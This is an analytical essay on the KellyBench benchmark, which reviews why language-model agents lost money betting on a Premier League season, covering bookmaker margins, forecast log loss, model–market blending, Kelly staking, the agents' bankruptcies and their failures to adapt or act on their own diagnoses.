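The bettor's growth is 0.0030 − 0.0061 = −0.0031, a loss of about 0.3% per match even if the bookmaker takes no margin. A bettor who knew the true probabilities would gain about 0.3%.

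With a 5.3% overround, every result pays the fair odds divided by 1.053, which subtracts ln(1.053), or about 0.052, from the growth. This is much more than the market's error in the example, so even the bettor who knew the true probabilities would lose nearly 5% of the bankroll per match.

### Why choosing bets lowers the bar

The idealised bettor does so badly because the method requires it to bet on every result, even at poor odds. Real bettors can hold back most of their money and bet only when the odds are good.

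In the example, the only good bet is Easthaven at 4.00, which has an edge of 8%. A bettor who knows the true probabilities and stakes 2.7% of the bankroll on it has an expected growth of about +0.001. The gain is small, but the same bettor lost nearly 5% when required to cover every result.

A selective bettor therefore only needs to find some results whose true probability is more than 5.3% higher, in relative terms, than the market's margin-free probability, rather than beat the market by 0.052 across all matches. For Easthaven, the true probability would have to be above 25%, compared with the market's 23.7%. KellyBench agents can be nearly this selective because the rules only require a token bet on each matchday.

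### How the models' forecasts compared with the market's

Log loss measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each match, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. In the opening fixture, one Claude Opus 4.6 run gave Manchester City a 33.0% chance of winning, while the market odds implied about 71% after removing the margin. City won, so the run's log loss was 1.11 and the market's was 0.34.

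Grady and colleagues subtracted the market's log loss from each model's, using only the bets the model placed. A positive gap means that the model's forecasts were worse:

| Model | Log-loss gap to the market |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 |

A gap of 0.016 means the market's probabilities for the actual results were typically about 1.6% higher than the model's, in relative terms. For Kimi K2.5, they were about 8% higher. Models with larger gaps also lost more money. Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses, though bad risk management often made them worse.

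KellyBench does not specify whether it removed the bookmaker's margin before calculating the market's log loss. If the forecasts covered home win, draw and away win, leaving the margin in would lower the market's log loss by 0.052 without making its forecasts more accurate. Correcting for that would put GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 ahead of the market. If the paper instead scored each bet as won or lost, the margin would make little difference.

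In one run, GPT-5.4 compared its model with the closing odds and found that the model was slightly worse, with a log loss of 0.974 against 0.971. Giving each of the three results a one-third chance scores 1.099, so the model improved on blind guessing by nearly as much as the odds did. But the idealised bettor who covers every result would need a log loss of about 0.919 to break even. The agent concluded that it could not beat the odds and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays.

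However, a model with a worse log loss than the market's can still have an edge. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that a bettor can make systematic profits with a less accurate model than the market's. A bookmaker has to offer odds on every match, but a bettor can choose which to take, so the bettor's model only has to identify often enough which outcomes the market underestimates.

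For example, suppose the market gives a team a 50% chance of winning a two-way contest, the true chance is 54% and the bettor's model estimates 70%. The model's error is four times the market's, and its log loss is worse by 0.053, about the same as GLM-5's gap. But the model correctly identifies the team as underpriced. With a 5.3% overround, the odds are about 1.90, so the bet has an edge of 2.6%. A bettor who makes small, equal bets like this will profit over time, but one who sizes the bets as if 70% were correct will stake far too much.

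Hubáček and Šír train their models to make errors unrelated to the market's. Their calculations mostly leave out the bookmaker's margin, so their proof does not show that such a model could overcome a margin of 5.3%. Many KellyBench agents fed the odds into their models, which is nearly the opposite of Hubáček and Šír's approach. One Gemini run used only five columns of bookmakers' odds, and Grady and colleagues say its predictions added noise to the market's forecast.

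### Why the biggest disagreements are often mistakes

A large gap between the model's probability and the market's can mean that either one is wrong, but when the market is accurate, the error is usually in the model. This is a problem for the natural strategy of betting wherever the model's probability is furthest above the market's.

Suppose the market's margin-free probability of 25% is right for each of a large group of teams, and a model's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a 5.3% overround, the odds are about 3.80. A bet appears to have an edge whenever the model's estimate is above 26.3%, which happens about 40% of the time. The estimates in those cases average nearly 30%, which implies an edge of about 13%, but the true edge on every one of these bets is −5%.

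Requiring a larger apparent edge doesn't help, because it only selects larger errors. With a minimum of 20%, the average apparent edge rises to about 29%, but the true edge is still −5%.

In a heavily traded market, an apparent edge of more than 200% is much more likely to come from an error in the model than from mispriced odds. The Opus run's bet on the opening fixture may be an extreme case. Its model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, while the odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%, an apparent edge of about 220%. A Kimi run calculated a 233% edge on Sheffield United, the bottom team in the league, because its model relied on the club's win rate across all eras.

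Overestimating a team's chances creates a larger false edge at long odds. An error of one percentage point creates a false edge of 1.5% at odds of 1.5, but 30% at odds of 30, according to Bao (2026) in *Data-Driven Decision Making in Sports Betting*, a bachelor's thesis on Premier League matches. This matters for KellyBench because 22 of the 25 runs systematically misjudged draws or longshots.

Bao compared two ways of choosing bets with the same forecasting model, which was about as accurate as the market:

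| Rule | Bets | Average odds | Profit per pound staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the largest disagreement with the market | 389 | 3.15 | 0.8% |
| Bet on the likeliest result, if the model's probability is sufficiently above the market's | 236 | 1.93 | 6.3% |

The comparison supports the argument about selection, but the 6.3% is weak evidence of a lasting edge. When Bao retrained the model season by season and tested a refined version of the second rule over seven seasons, the refined rule lost 20.9% of the money staked in one season and 17.6% in another.

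### Blending the model with the market

William Benter, who ran a horse-racing betting syndicate in Hong Kong, developed a way to reduce these errors. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a paper first published in 1994, combines a model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. Sung and Johnson (2007), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models*, describe the method:

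1. Build a model from information about the horses and jockeys, without using the odds.
2. On a separate set of past races, find the combination of the model's and the market's probabilities that best predicts the winners.

If p(x) is the model's probability for result x and q(x) is the market's, the blended probability is:

q(x)ᵅ p(x)ᵝ / Σ q(y)ᵅ p(y)ᵝ

The sum covers all possible results y, so the blended probabilities add up to 100%. The weights α and β come from the past races. If the model adds no information to the odds, β will be close to zero and the blend will be close to the market's forecast. β will be larger if the model has often been right where its forecasts differed from the market's.

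The opening fixture shows what blending can do. The weights here are invented, with α equal to 1 − β:

| | Burnley win | Draw | Manchester City win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal odds | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.33 |
| Market, margin removed | 11.8% | 17.2% | 71.0% |
| Opus 4.6 run's model | 40.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% |
| Blend with β = 0.2 | 15.9% | 19.8% | 64.3% |
| Blend with β = 0.05 | 12.7% | 17.8% | 69.4% |

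With β = 0.2, the apparent edge on Burnley falls from about 220% to 27%. With β = 0.05, it falls to 2%, and the apparent edge on the draw falls from 48% to −2%, so the agent would no longer bet on the draw.

Blending a model's probability with the market's can turn a bet's expected profit from positive to negative when the odds include a margin. The blended probability stays above the market's, but it may not exceed it by enough to cover the margin. The draw's blended probability of 17.8% is above the market's 17.2% but below the 18.2% needed to break even. Data Golf, a golf statistics site, describes an initial objection that blending should never make a profitable bet unprofitable, which is true for this kind of blend if the odds have no margin.

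Sung and Johnson tested the two-step method on 565 races at Wolverhampton, a British racecourse, after fitting their models to 1,110 earlier races. They compared it with a one-step model that used the odds and the other information together. Both made money, but the two-step method made substantially more.

The blogger cyda (2020) reports in *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* that Benter's operation made a profit in four of five seasons, even though the track kept about 19% of the money bet. A bettor can therefore overcome a margin much larger than KellyBench's if the market's errors are large enough. But Benter bet against odds set by the public, and making his system highly profitable took about ten person-years.

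In KellyBench, one Opus 4.6 run lost money on the first day, then switched to a blend of its own forecasts and the market's. Its bankroll recovered from £135 to a final £219, almost exactly what it started with. One run isn't enough to tell whether the blend gave the agent an edge or the agent got lucky.

### Is the Premier League market too efficient to beat?

A market is efficient if its prices already reflect the available information. If Premier League odds are efficient, then no model could expect to make money from the data in KellyBench.

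*Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market* (Elaad, Reade and Singleton, 2020) tested whether the odds of 51 bookmakers just before kick-off were systematically too high or too low for home wins, draws, away wins, favourites or outsiders. The data included 3,039 Premier League matches from 2010–11 to 2017–18, with an average overround of 4.8%. The study found no statistically significant bias.

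The study also examined 13 bookmakers individually across the top four English divisions. For 12 of them, other bookmakers' odds contained information that would have improved their own. But that information explained at most 0.1% of the variation in their forecast errors, so it would have been worth very little to a bettor.

These tests rule out large, simple biases, such as consistently overpriced draws, but they leave open whether a model with detailed data on teams and players could find an edge. Grady and colleagues cite the study when they describe the Premier League as widely regarded as one of the most efficient prediction markets in the world. The study does not directly support a claim that strong, because it compared the league only with lower English divisions and found no significant bias in those either.

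Later evidence is more mixed. Carl Singleton, Giovanni Angelini and Luca De Angelis studied the betting exchange Betfair (University of Reading, *New journal article informational efficiency and behaviour within in play prediction markets*). They found mispricing both before and during matches, with a bias towards favourites (Singleton, 2022). The mispricing tended to increase after surprises, such as a late goal by an outsider. KellyBench agents could not have exploited this increase, because they can only bet before kick-off.

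The master's thesis *Machine Learning in Football Betting* (Allerød and Bargisen, 2025) applied Hubáček and Šír's idea to Betfair odds in Europe's top five leagues. Its strategies lost money without extra filters. The best filtered strategy grew by 3.71% a year, which suggests that any edge available to a model of this kind is small. The thesis used exchange odds instead of bookmakers' odds, so its result does not show that the strategy would have been profitable in KellyBench.

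Grady and colleagues respond to the efficiency objection, as they do to the missing data, by arguing that the models underused the data they had and could have drawn on the odds, as Benter did. The first point is reasonable, but better modelling might only bring the agents closer to breaking even. Drawing on the odds helps only if the market makes errors that the agent's data can reveal. If the odds are fully efficient, the agent can't improve on the market's forecast by blending in its own, and the best strategy is to make the smallest bets allowed. One human forecaster did make a profit on the same season, but on only 39 bets.

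### What would a bettor with no skill have lost?

If the odds are accurate apart from an evenly spread margin, even a bettor with terrible forecasts should lose only about the usual 5p per pound staked. Bad forecasts can still increase the total loss by leading the bettor to bet more often or stake more.

A bettor with no skill is a useful baseline for the KellyBench results. If that bettor stakes 2% of the current bankroll on each bet, the average loss is about 0.1% of the bankroll per bet. After 200 bets, the expected loss is about 18% of the starting bankroll (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

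The table repeats the calculation for each model's average number of bets. It is only illustrative, because Grady and colleagues do not publish average stakes:

| Model | Average bets | Expected loss with 2% stakes | Expected loss with 5% stakes | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | 11% | 25% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 202 | 18% | 40% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5 | 221 | 20% | 43% | 51.6% |
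| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | 30% | 60% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 178 | 16% | 36% | 89.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost less than the unskilled bettor would at either stake. Most GPT-5.4 runs staked 4–8% of the bankroll at a time, so the 5% column is probably the better comparison for that model. Opus 4.6 often bet £2 to £5, or about 1–2% of the starting bankroll, so the 2% column is more relevant. Each model's average is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points, so these results are not strong evidence of skill. Neither model beat the bookmaker's margin, but the results give no reason to think that either bet worse than chance.

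GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more than the unskilled bettor would with 5% stakes. Their stakes were about this size in some runs and larger in others, so the bookmaker's margin could account for much of their losses too. The margin does not so easily explain Kimi K2.5's loss of 89.6%, because an unskilled bettor making 178 bets would have to stake about a quarter of the bankroll every time to expect to lose that much from the margin alone.

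## Bet sizing, the Kelly criterion and ruin

How fast a bettor's bankroll grows or shrinks depends on the stakes as well as on whether the forecasts give the bettor an edge. The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run, provided the bettor knows the true probability of winning.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler almost certainly goes broke.

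Suppose someone with £220 makes ten even-money bets in a row, each with a 55% chance of winning, and stakes everything each time. The average result is about £571, but they have a 99.75% chance of ending with nothing and a 0.25% chance of ending with £225,280.

Kelly's solution was to stake a fixed share of the bankroll, chosen to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so over a long series the average logarithmic growth per bet settles close to its expected value. He stressed that this reason has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

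### Deriving the stake

Let *p* be the true probability of winning and *b* the profit per pound staked on a winning bet, which is the decimal odds minus one. If the bettor stakes a share *f* of the bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The expected growth per bet, in logarithms, is:

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this function is:

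g′(f) = pb/(1 + bf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f)

With no stake, the slope is *bp* − (1 − *p*), which is the bettor's edge. If the edge is positive, a small stake increases growth. The slope then falls steadily as the stake rises, so growth has a single peak where the slope is zero:

pb(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + bf)

The term *pbf* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

f\* = (bp − (1 − p))/b = edge / (decimal odds − 1)

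If the edge is zero or negative, the best stake is zero. For Easthaven at 4.00, with an edge of 8%, the formula gives a stake of 0.08/3, or 2.7% of the bankroll. With the same edge, the stake would be 8% at odds of 2.00 but only 0.9% at 10.0, because bets at long odds lose more often.

### An even-money example

At even money, the decimal odds are 2.00 and *b* is 1. With a 55% chance of winning, the edge is 10% and the Kelly stake is 10% of the bankroll. Expected growth at that stake is 0.0050 per bet. A 5% stake gives 0.0038, about three-quarters as much. A 20% stake gives −0.0001, so doubling the Kelly stake removes all the growth.

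The next table shows what happens to £220 over 200 bets if the bettor wins exactly the expected number. The bettor believes the chance of winning is 55% in every row, but that is true only in the first.

| True chance of winning | Wins | 5% stakes | 10% stakes | 20% stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 110 | £466 | £599 | £214 |
| 50% | 100 | £171 | £81 | £4 |
| 47.5% | 95 | £104 | £30 | £0.49 |

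In the second row, the bets are fair, so the average profit is zero, but the bankroll still shrinks. A win and a loss at 10% stakes multiply it by 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, a loss of 1% for each pair. The third row is the most relevant to KellyBench, because 47.5% is the market's probability for a result priced at 2.00 once the margin is removed. A bettor who mistakes that probability for 55% and follows the Kelly formula exactly loses 87% of the bankroll.

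### Why professionals stake less than the formula prescribes

Edward Thorp, the mathematician who developed card counting in blackjack, brought Kelly's rule into practical use. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, a paper first presented in 1997, gives a simple approximation for small bets. Staking *c* times the Kelly amount produces *c*(2 − *c*) times the maximum growth:

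| Share of the Kelly stake | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half the bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 44% | 1 in 128 |
| One half | 75% | 1 in 8 |
| Full | 100% | 1 in 2 |
| Double | 0% | Certain |

The last column assumes that the bettor knows the true probabilities and keeps betting indefinitely. Even then, full Kelly staking has a 50% chance of halving the starting bankroll at some point. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors prefer stakes near half Kelly, which reduces growth by a quarter but makes losses along the way much smaller.

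Uncertainty about the edge is another reason to stake less. If the true edge is half the estimate, a full Kelly stake based on that estimate is twice the correct size and growth falls to zero, while a half Kelly stake is correct. Estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, partly because a system that did well on past data may have been lucky.

Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994 with a $50,000 bankroll and conservative estimates. The system made $123,000 over 101 days of betting, with a typical edge of about 6%. William Benter's horse-racing syndicate also used fractional Kelly stakes, according to Grady and colleagues.

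Under Thorp's approximation, a bettor using quarter-Kelly stakes can overestimate their edge up to eightfold and still have positive expected growth. But if they have no edge, staking a smaller fraction only slows the losses.

A season is also too short to show which fraction of the Kelly stake is best. For a bettor with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet, Thorp calculates that after 10,000 bets full Kelly's expected lead over half Kelly is only half a standard deviation, so it would be behind about 30% of the time. KellyBench's models averaged between 115 and 360 bets per season.

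### Burnley against Manchester City

The Claude Opus 4.6 run that bet on the opening fixture used quarter-Kelly stakes. Its model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, at odds of 8.0, so the full Kelly stake was:

f\* = (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7 = 31.5%

A quarter of that is 7.9% of the bankroll, or £17.35 of £220, and the agent bet £17. It made two other bets on the match:

| Bet | Model's probability | Odds | Quarter-Kelly stake | Actual stake |
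|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 40.1% | 8.0 | £17.35 | £17 |
| Draw | 26.9% | 5.5 | £5.86 | £6 |
| Under 2.5 goals | 49.5% | 2.2 | £4.08 | £5 |

City won 3–0, so all three bets lost, for a total of £28, or 12.7% of the bankroll. The first two stakes follow the formula to the nearest pound. The third is slightly high, probably because the script had a minimum stake. Grady and colleagues note that a minimum of £2 to £5 set the size of many of Opus's bets.

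The formula was therefore applied correctly to a bad probability. At the market's margin-free probability of 11.8% for Burnley, the edge is negative and the Kelly stake is zero. Burnley would have needed about a 16% chance for a £17 bet to have positive expected growth. A blended forecast with 20% weight on the model and 80% on the market would have given Burnley a 15.9% chance and cut the quarter-Kelly stake to about £2.

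The agent would have lost more if it had sized its bets on a Burnley win and a draw together. It calculated each stake separately, although the two are alternative results of the same match. A winning bet on one partly covers a losing bet on the other, so a bettor who trusts both probabilities can stake more on the pair. Kelly gives a method for such cases that allows for the bookmaker's margin. With the Opus model's probabilities, this method gives full-Kelly stakes of 34.1% on Burnley and 18.2% on the draw, compared with 31.5% and 10.7% when calculated separately. At quarter-Kelly, the two bets would have lost about £29 instead of £23. *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, a discussion paper on bets with several possible winners, also finds that the best joint strategy is more aggressive than treating each result separately.

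### How a bankroll reaches zero

A bettor who always stakes a fixed share of the current bankroll, one bet at a time, can never lose all of it. The stakes shrink with the bankroll, so each loss removes only part of what is left. If that share is 8%, ten straight losses reduce £220 to £96. Flat stakes of £17.60, 8% of the starting amount, would leave £44, and after two more losses the bettor couldn't cover a full stake.

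Thorp points out that a minimum bet makes ruin possible in practice, although the risk is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the bankroll. KellyBench accepts stakes of less than a penny, so its rules do not force anyone into bankruptcy, but an agent can recreate the risk by setting a minimum stake in its own script. A £5 minimum is 2.3% of a £220 bankroll, 10% of £50 and all of the last £5.

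Simultaneous bets can also reduce a bankroll to zero. If a script calculates every stake from the morning's bankroll, ten bets of 10% commit all the money before any match has finished. Thorp shows that for a few independent bets with small edges, the ideal stakes are only slightly lower than for single bets, but when two bets win and lose together, each stake should be about half as large.

A bankruptcy in KellyBench therefore points to something other than strict proportional staking, such as flat or minimum stakes, an all-in bet or too many bets at once. Grady and colleagues counted three related failures across the 25 seeds:

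| Failure | Seeds |
|---|---|
| Lost the entire bankroll | 6 |
| Used no Kelly or other principled stake sizing when betting | 9 |
| Wrote Kelly code but never called it when betting | 7 |

The categories can overlap, so between 9 and 16 seeds had at least one of the two staking problems. Nearly every model's reasoning included discussion of Kelly staking. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function that returned zero whenever the edge was negative, so the mathematics was not the obstacle.

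### The six bankrupt runs

The Kimi run with that function never used it. The model repeatedly failed to format its tool calls correctly, and one malformed call bet £251, 98% of its bankroll, on Burnley against Luton (about £114,000 in the paper's rescaled amounts). The run must have had about £256 before the bet, so it was 16% ahead for the season when this accident nearly wiped it out.

Kimi's other bankruptcy was deliberate. The agent had removed its minimum probability for a bet, which allowed it to bet on outcomes it gave less than a 30% chance. It then overrode its Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet.

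Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in three runs:

- One placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll, and never recovered. It had no minimum expected profit for a bet. Only nine matches remained in the opening round, so at least four of the thirteen must have been additional bets on a match it had already backed.
- Another loosened its minimum expected profit to −10%. It would therefore accept bets that its own model expected to lose up to 10p per pound, for which the Kelly stake is zero.
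- The third wrote Kelly code, never ran it and bet a flat £10 each time.

The flat £10 stakes would have been dangerous even with forecasts no worse than chance. Suppose a bettor with no edge starts with £220 and makes 360 such bets, Gemini's average, at odds of 3.00 with the usual margin. This bettor would go broke in nearly two seasons out of three. Staking 4.5% of the current bankroll each time, the same share as the first £10 bet, would prevent bankruptcy, but a typical season would still end with about £48.

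The sixth bankruptcy, a GLM-5 run that lasted until matchday 76, is harder to explain. Grady and colleagues say it used quarter-Kelly stakes, which never exceed a quarter of the bankroll on one bet. Simultaneous bets, a minimum stake or a coding error could still have bankrupted it, but the paper does not give the cause.

### Staking errors in the runs that survived

Gemini's only profitable run had a staking bug too. Its code calculated Kelly stakes from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll. The stakes did not grow as the bankroll rose towards its final £294, so the agent could not compound its winnings. The bug did limited harm because the run was winning. If the bankroll had fallen to £100, every stake would have been twice the intended size.

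A different Gemini run won a £100 bet early in the season, staking 45% of its starting bankroll. It kept the same strategy for the rest of the season and lost 63.6%.

GPT-5.4 discussed the Kelly criterion at length but generally staked a fixed percentage of its bankroll, mostly 4–8%. This protects against ruin but ignores the odds. The most valuable bet in its results, the £8.64 bet that rescued its best run, was 8% of the bankroll at odds of 10.0. At those odds, 8% is the full Kelly stake only if the bet has a 17.2% chance of winning, which is a 72% edge. The odds implied a 10% chance, so the bet was probably much too large.

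The best Opus 4.6 run reported a return of 9,858% in its test on past data, because the model's training data included the results. An agent that believed this figure might have bet heavily, but the run used quarter-Kelly stakes capped at 8% of the bankroll, and it finished 21.5% ahead. A single profitable season may have been luck, but the cap limited how much the run could lose on any one bet where it overestimated its edge.

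### How much of the loss came from staking?

Grady and colleagues rightly blame weak forecasts for the models' failure to profit, because no choice of stakes can create an expected profit without an edge.

The size of the losses depends much more on staking. For small bets, Thorp's approximation for growth is:

g ≈ (edge × f) − (variance × f²)/2

The variance here is of the profit per pound staked. Doubling the stake doubles the first term, which is the loss from a negative edge, and quadruples the second, which is the growth lost to large swings.

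The table applies this to a bettor with no skill, who makes 200 bets at odds of 3.00 and loses 5p per pound staked on average:

| Stake | Cost per bet from the margin | Cost per bet from swings | Typical final bankroll from £220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.04% | £167 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.24% | £83 |
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.93% | £13 |

The forecasts are equally bad in every row, but the typical loss ranges from 24% to 94%. The average losses are smaller, as in the earlier comparison with an unskilled bettor, because they include a few very lucky seasons. At stakes above about 5%, the swings cost more than the bookmaker's margin does.

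Bankruptcy explains only part of the gap between the models. Without its bankrupt run, GLM-5's average loss falls from 51.6% to 39.5%. Kimi K2.5's average loss falls only from 89.6% to about 83%, so its surviving runs were almost as bad. Gemini's falls the most, from 66% to 15%, but only two of its runs survived, and one of them made a 33.7% profit. Leaving out the bankruptcies makes all three models look better because it removes their worst results.

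The two causes are hard to separate because the more an agent overestimates a team's chances, the larger its Kelly stake. A flat 2% stake is a cruder rule, but on Burnley it would have cost £4.40 instead of £17. An agent that has not established how accurate its probabilities are may therefore lose less by staking a small flat percentage than by using a correctly coded Kelly rule.

A direct test would recalculate each run's season from its recorded probabilities, using the same cautious staking rule for every model. Any remaining differences would come mainly from the forecasts and the choice of bets. Grady and colleagues do not report such a test. The available evidence suggests that better staking could have prevented most bankruptcies and greatly reduced the largest losses, but probably would not have made any model profitable on average.

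## Adapting during the season and acting on a diagnosis

An agent that starts the season with poor forecasts or reckless stakes has 119 more matchdays to correct them, with new results after each one. But football is non-stationary, meaning the process the agent predicts changes over time. Clubs buy and sell players, replace managers and move between divisions, so a model that fits past seasons well can forecast the current one poorly.

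Grady and colleagues illustrate the problem with a procedure that chose a model's inputs by checking which ones improved its forecasts on one set of past matches. None of those inputs improved the forecasts on other matches. The researchers link this partly to the 2019–20 and 2020–21 seasons, when the pandemic changed playing conditions. The procedure may also have chosen inputs that fit the first set of matches by chance, which will happen if enough inputs are tried, even when playing conditions stay the same.

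### The three promoted clubs

Each season three clubs drop out of the Premier League and three from the Championship replace them. The promoted clubs in 2023–24 were Luton Town, Burnley and Sheffield United. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, before the match records begin, so the agents had no Premier League results for it. Burnley's latest Premier League results were from 2021–22 and Sheffield United's from 2020–21. The three clubs played in 108 of the season's 380 matches, so an agent that misjudged them would misjudge more than a quarter of the fixtures.

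The player records cover the Championship, but Championship clubs play Premier League opponents only in occasional cup ties and usually change their squads after promotion. A model therefore has little evidence of how well a club's Championship form will carry over to the Premier League.

The Claude Opus 4.6 run that backed Burnley on the opening day later worked out that its forecasting model was flawed because it relied mostly on how often home teams win in general. The model probably gave Burnley a 40.1% chance against the champions largely because Burnley were at home.

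An agent could have done better by giving each promoted club the typical record of earlier promoted clubs and adjusting it as results came in. It can identify promoted clubs by comparing each season's list of teams with the previous one, and the match records contain more than 80 earlier examples. This method would avoid treating Luton as an average team, though it would miss the differences between promoted clubs.

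Grady and colleagues found that 22 of the 25 seeds had no general way of handling promoted clubs. They do not identify the other three and write elsewhere that no model implemented a general solution.

At the start of the season, one GLM-5 run noticed that Luton had no past matches and concluded that its apparent edge in betting on Luton was an error in its prediction model. It added a rule to skip Luton's matches, which made up 38 of the 108 affected fixtures, but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United. The run lost 62.1%.

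A GPT-5.4 run relied on the odds instead. It gave its forecasting model a separate column for each team, with a 1 for the team that was playing and a 0 for the others, and set the software to ignore unknown names. Luton therefore had only 0s, and the model had to forecast its matches from other inputs, including the odds. This is a reasonable choice, though Grady and colleagues call it an elegant "non-solution". An agent with no data on a team has no good reason to depart from the bookmaker's odds, and a forecast close to the odds rarely leads to a bet. However, the setting only works for names missing from the training data. Burnley and Sheffield United had played in the league before, so the model may still have relied on their old results.

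A GPT-5.4 run, possibly the same one, also measured the share of a team's last 20 matches that were in the Championship. This share can be calculated for any promoted club and falls as the club plays more Premier League matches, so it comes closer to a general solution.

### Refitting the model and changing the strategy

An agent can adapt by refitting its model, which means running the same method again with the new results included. It can also change its strategy after poor results, for example by replacing the model or reducing its stakes.

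Refitting alone may achieve little. The records contain more than 11,500 Premier League matches from before the test season, and half a season adds only 190. If the model gives every match equal weight, the new results make up less than 2% of its data. Refitting matters much more if the model gives recent matches extra weight. A model can also respond to new results without refitting if its inputs include each team's recent form and the agent's script keeps that input up to date.

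Grady and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how often the agents refitted their models. They write that most runs never did so after the season started, but their table of failures counts only 7 of 25. Their descriptions of individual runs support the higher figure. Four Gemini 3.1 Pro runs did not refit, and apparently neither did three Opus 4.6 runs and two GPT-5.4 runs, for a total of nine. Grady and colleagues also rate Kimi K2.5's adaptation as "None", and counting all five Kimi runs would bring the total to 14, a narrow majority.

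Changes of strategy were rare, and the main examples come from the two best models:

- One Opus 4.6 run replaced its model with a blend of a new model and the market's forecast.
- Another Opus run cut its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. This reduces each calculated stake by 40%, although the minimum stakes in Opus's scripts may have cancelled much of the effect.
- One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets on most matchdays after concluding that it had no edge.

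Changing strategy after every bad spell would also have been unwise, because the results of a short series of bets are mostly luck. A bettor with a real 5% edge who makes 30 bets at odds of 3.00 will lose money more than a third of the time.

One GPT-5.4 run shows the danger of choosing a betting rule by its past returns. It tracked the returns from four rules and used whichever had done best so far. Grady and colleagues consider this GPT-5.4's most sophisticated strategy, but it lost 32.9%, the model's worst result. Suppose that four rules have no predictive value and that each has been used for 30 separate bets at odds of 3.00, with an expected loss of 5p per pound staked. On average, the best of the four will still show a profit of about 21p per pound.

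The GPT-5.4 run that switched to penny bets had better evidence because it compared the accuracy of its forecasts with that of the closing odds. An agent can make this comparison for every match, including those it did not bet on, and one lucky win at long odds distorts it less.

### Did adapting reduce the losses?

Grady and colleagues report that the runs that adapted more lost less:

| Adaptation | Average return | Probable number of seeds |
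|---|---|---|
| Full | −11.1% | 6 |
| Partial | −49.6% | 13 |
| None | −70.0% | 6 |

KellyBench does not give the size of each group, but if the groups include all 25 seeds, only the sizes in the last column fit the overall average return of −45.3%.

The better models adapted more, so the differences do not show that adapting saved money. Grouping the runs by model alone produces almost the same gap. The ten GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 runs returned an average of −9.6%, and the fifteen runs of the other three models averaged −69.1%.

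Comparing runs of the same model avoids this problem but leaves very few runs. Two of the five Opus runs adapted during the season. One returned −0.3%, and the other's return is unclear. Depending on which run it was, the two adaptive runs averaged between −22.5% and −7%, and the other three between −14% and −4%, so either group could have had the higher average. The most profitable Opus run returned 21.5% and used the same approach all season.

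Gemini's only run that refitted its model made 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. Grady and colleagues take this as a sign that refitting is important. But the profitable run also kept its stakes small, and three of the others went bankrupt after serious mistakes in choosing or sizing their bets. Because only one run refitted its model, the effect of refitting can't be separated from that of staking or luck.

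Large losses can also prevent adaptation. An agent that goes bankrupt early has no chance to change its approach on later matchdays, so its run may count as static partly because of the bankruptcy.

### Diagnoses the agents did not act on

Some agents worked out what was wrong but did not fix it. Researchers call this failure to act on available knowledge the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small Google model, using a game in which several buttons give random rewards. The model had to score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for rarely tried buttons, then press the one with the highest score.

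Gemma 2 identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the button that had scored best so far. Gemma 2 is much weaker than the models in KellyBench, so these figures are a poor guide to how often those models fail to act on a correct diagnosis.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, distinguish failing to act on information from not having it. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They divide the expected loss from each move into two parts:

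Δ = R + I

R, the belief-action gap, is the value lost when the model doesn't choose the best move given its beliefs about its situation. I is the value lost because those beliefs are uncertain. When the model reasoned before moving, R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 on average, but I rose from 0.214 to 0.314. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then tried to move that way. Okcu and colleagues caution that these measures do not identify the cause of each failure.

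Both experiments have a known right answer at each step, whereas the evidence in KellyBench is what the agents wrote about their own strategies. Their diagnoses can be wrong even when they sound confident.

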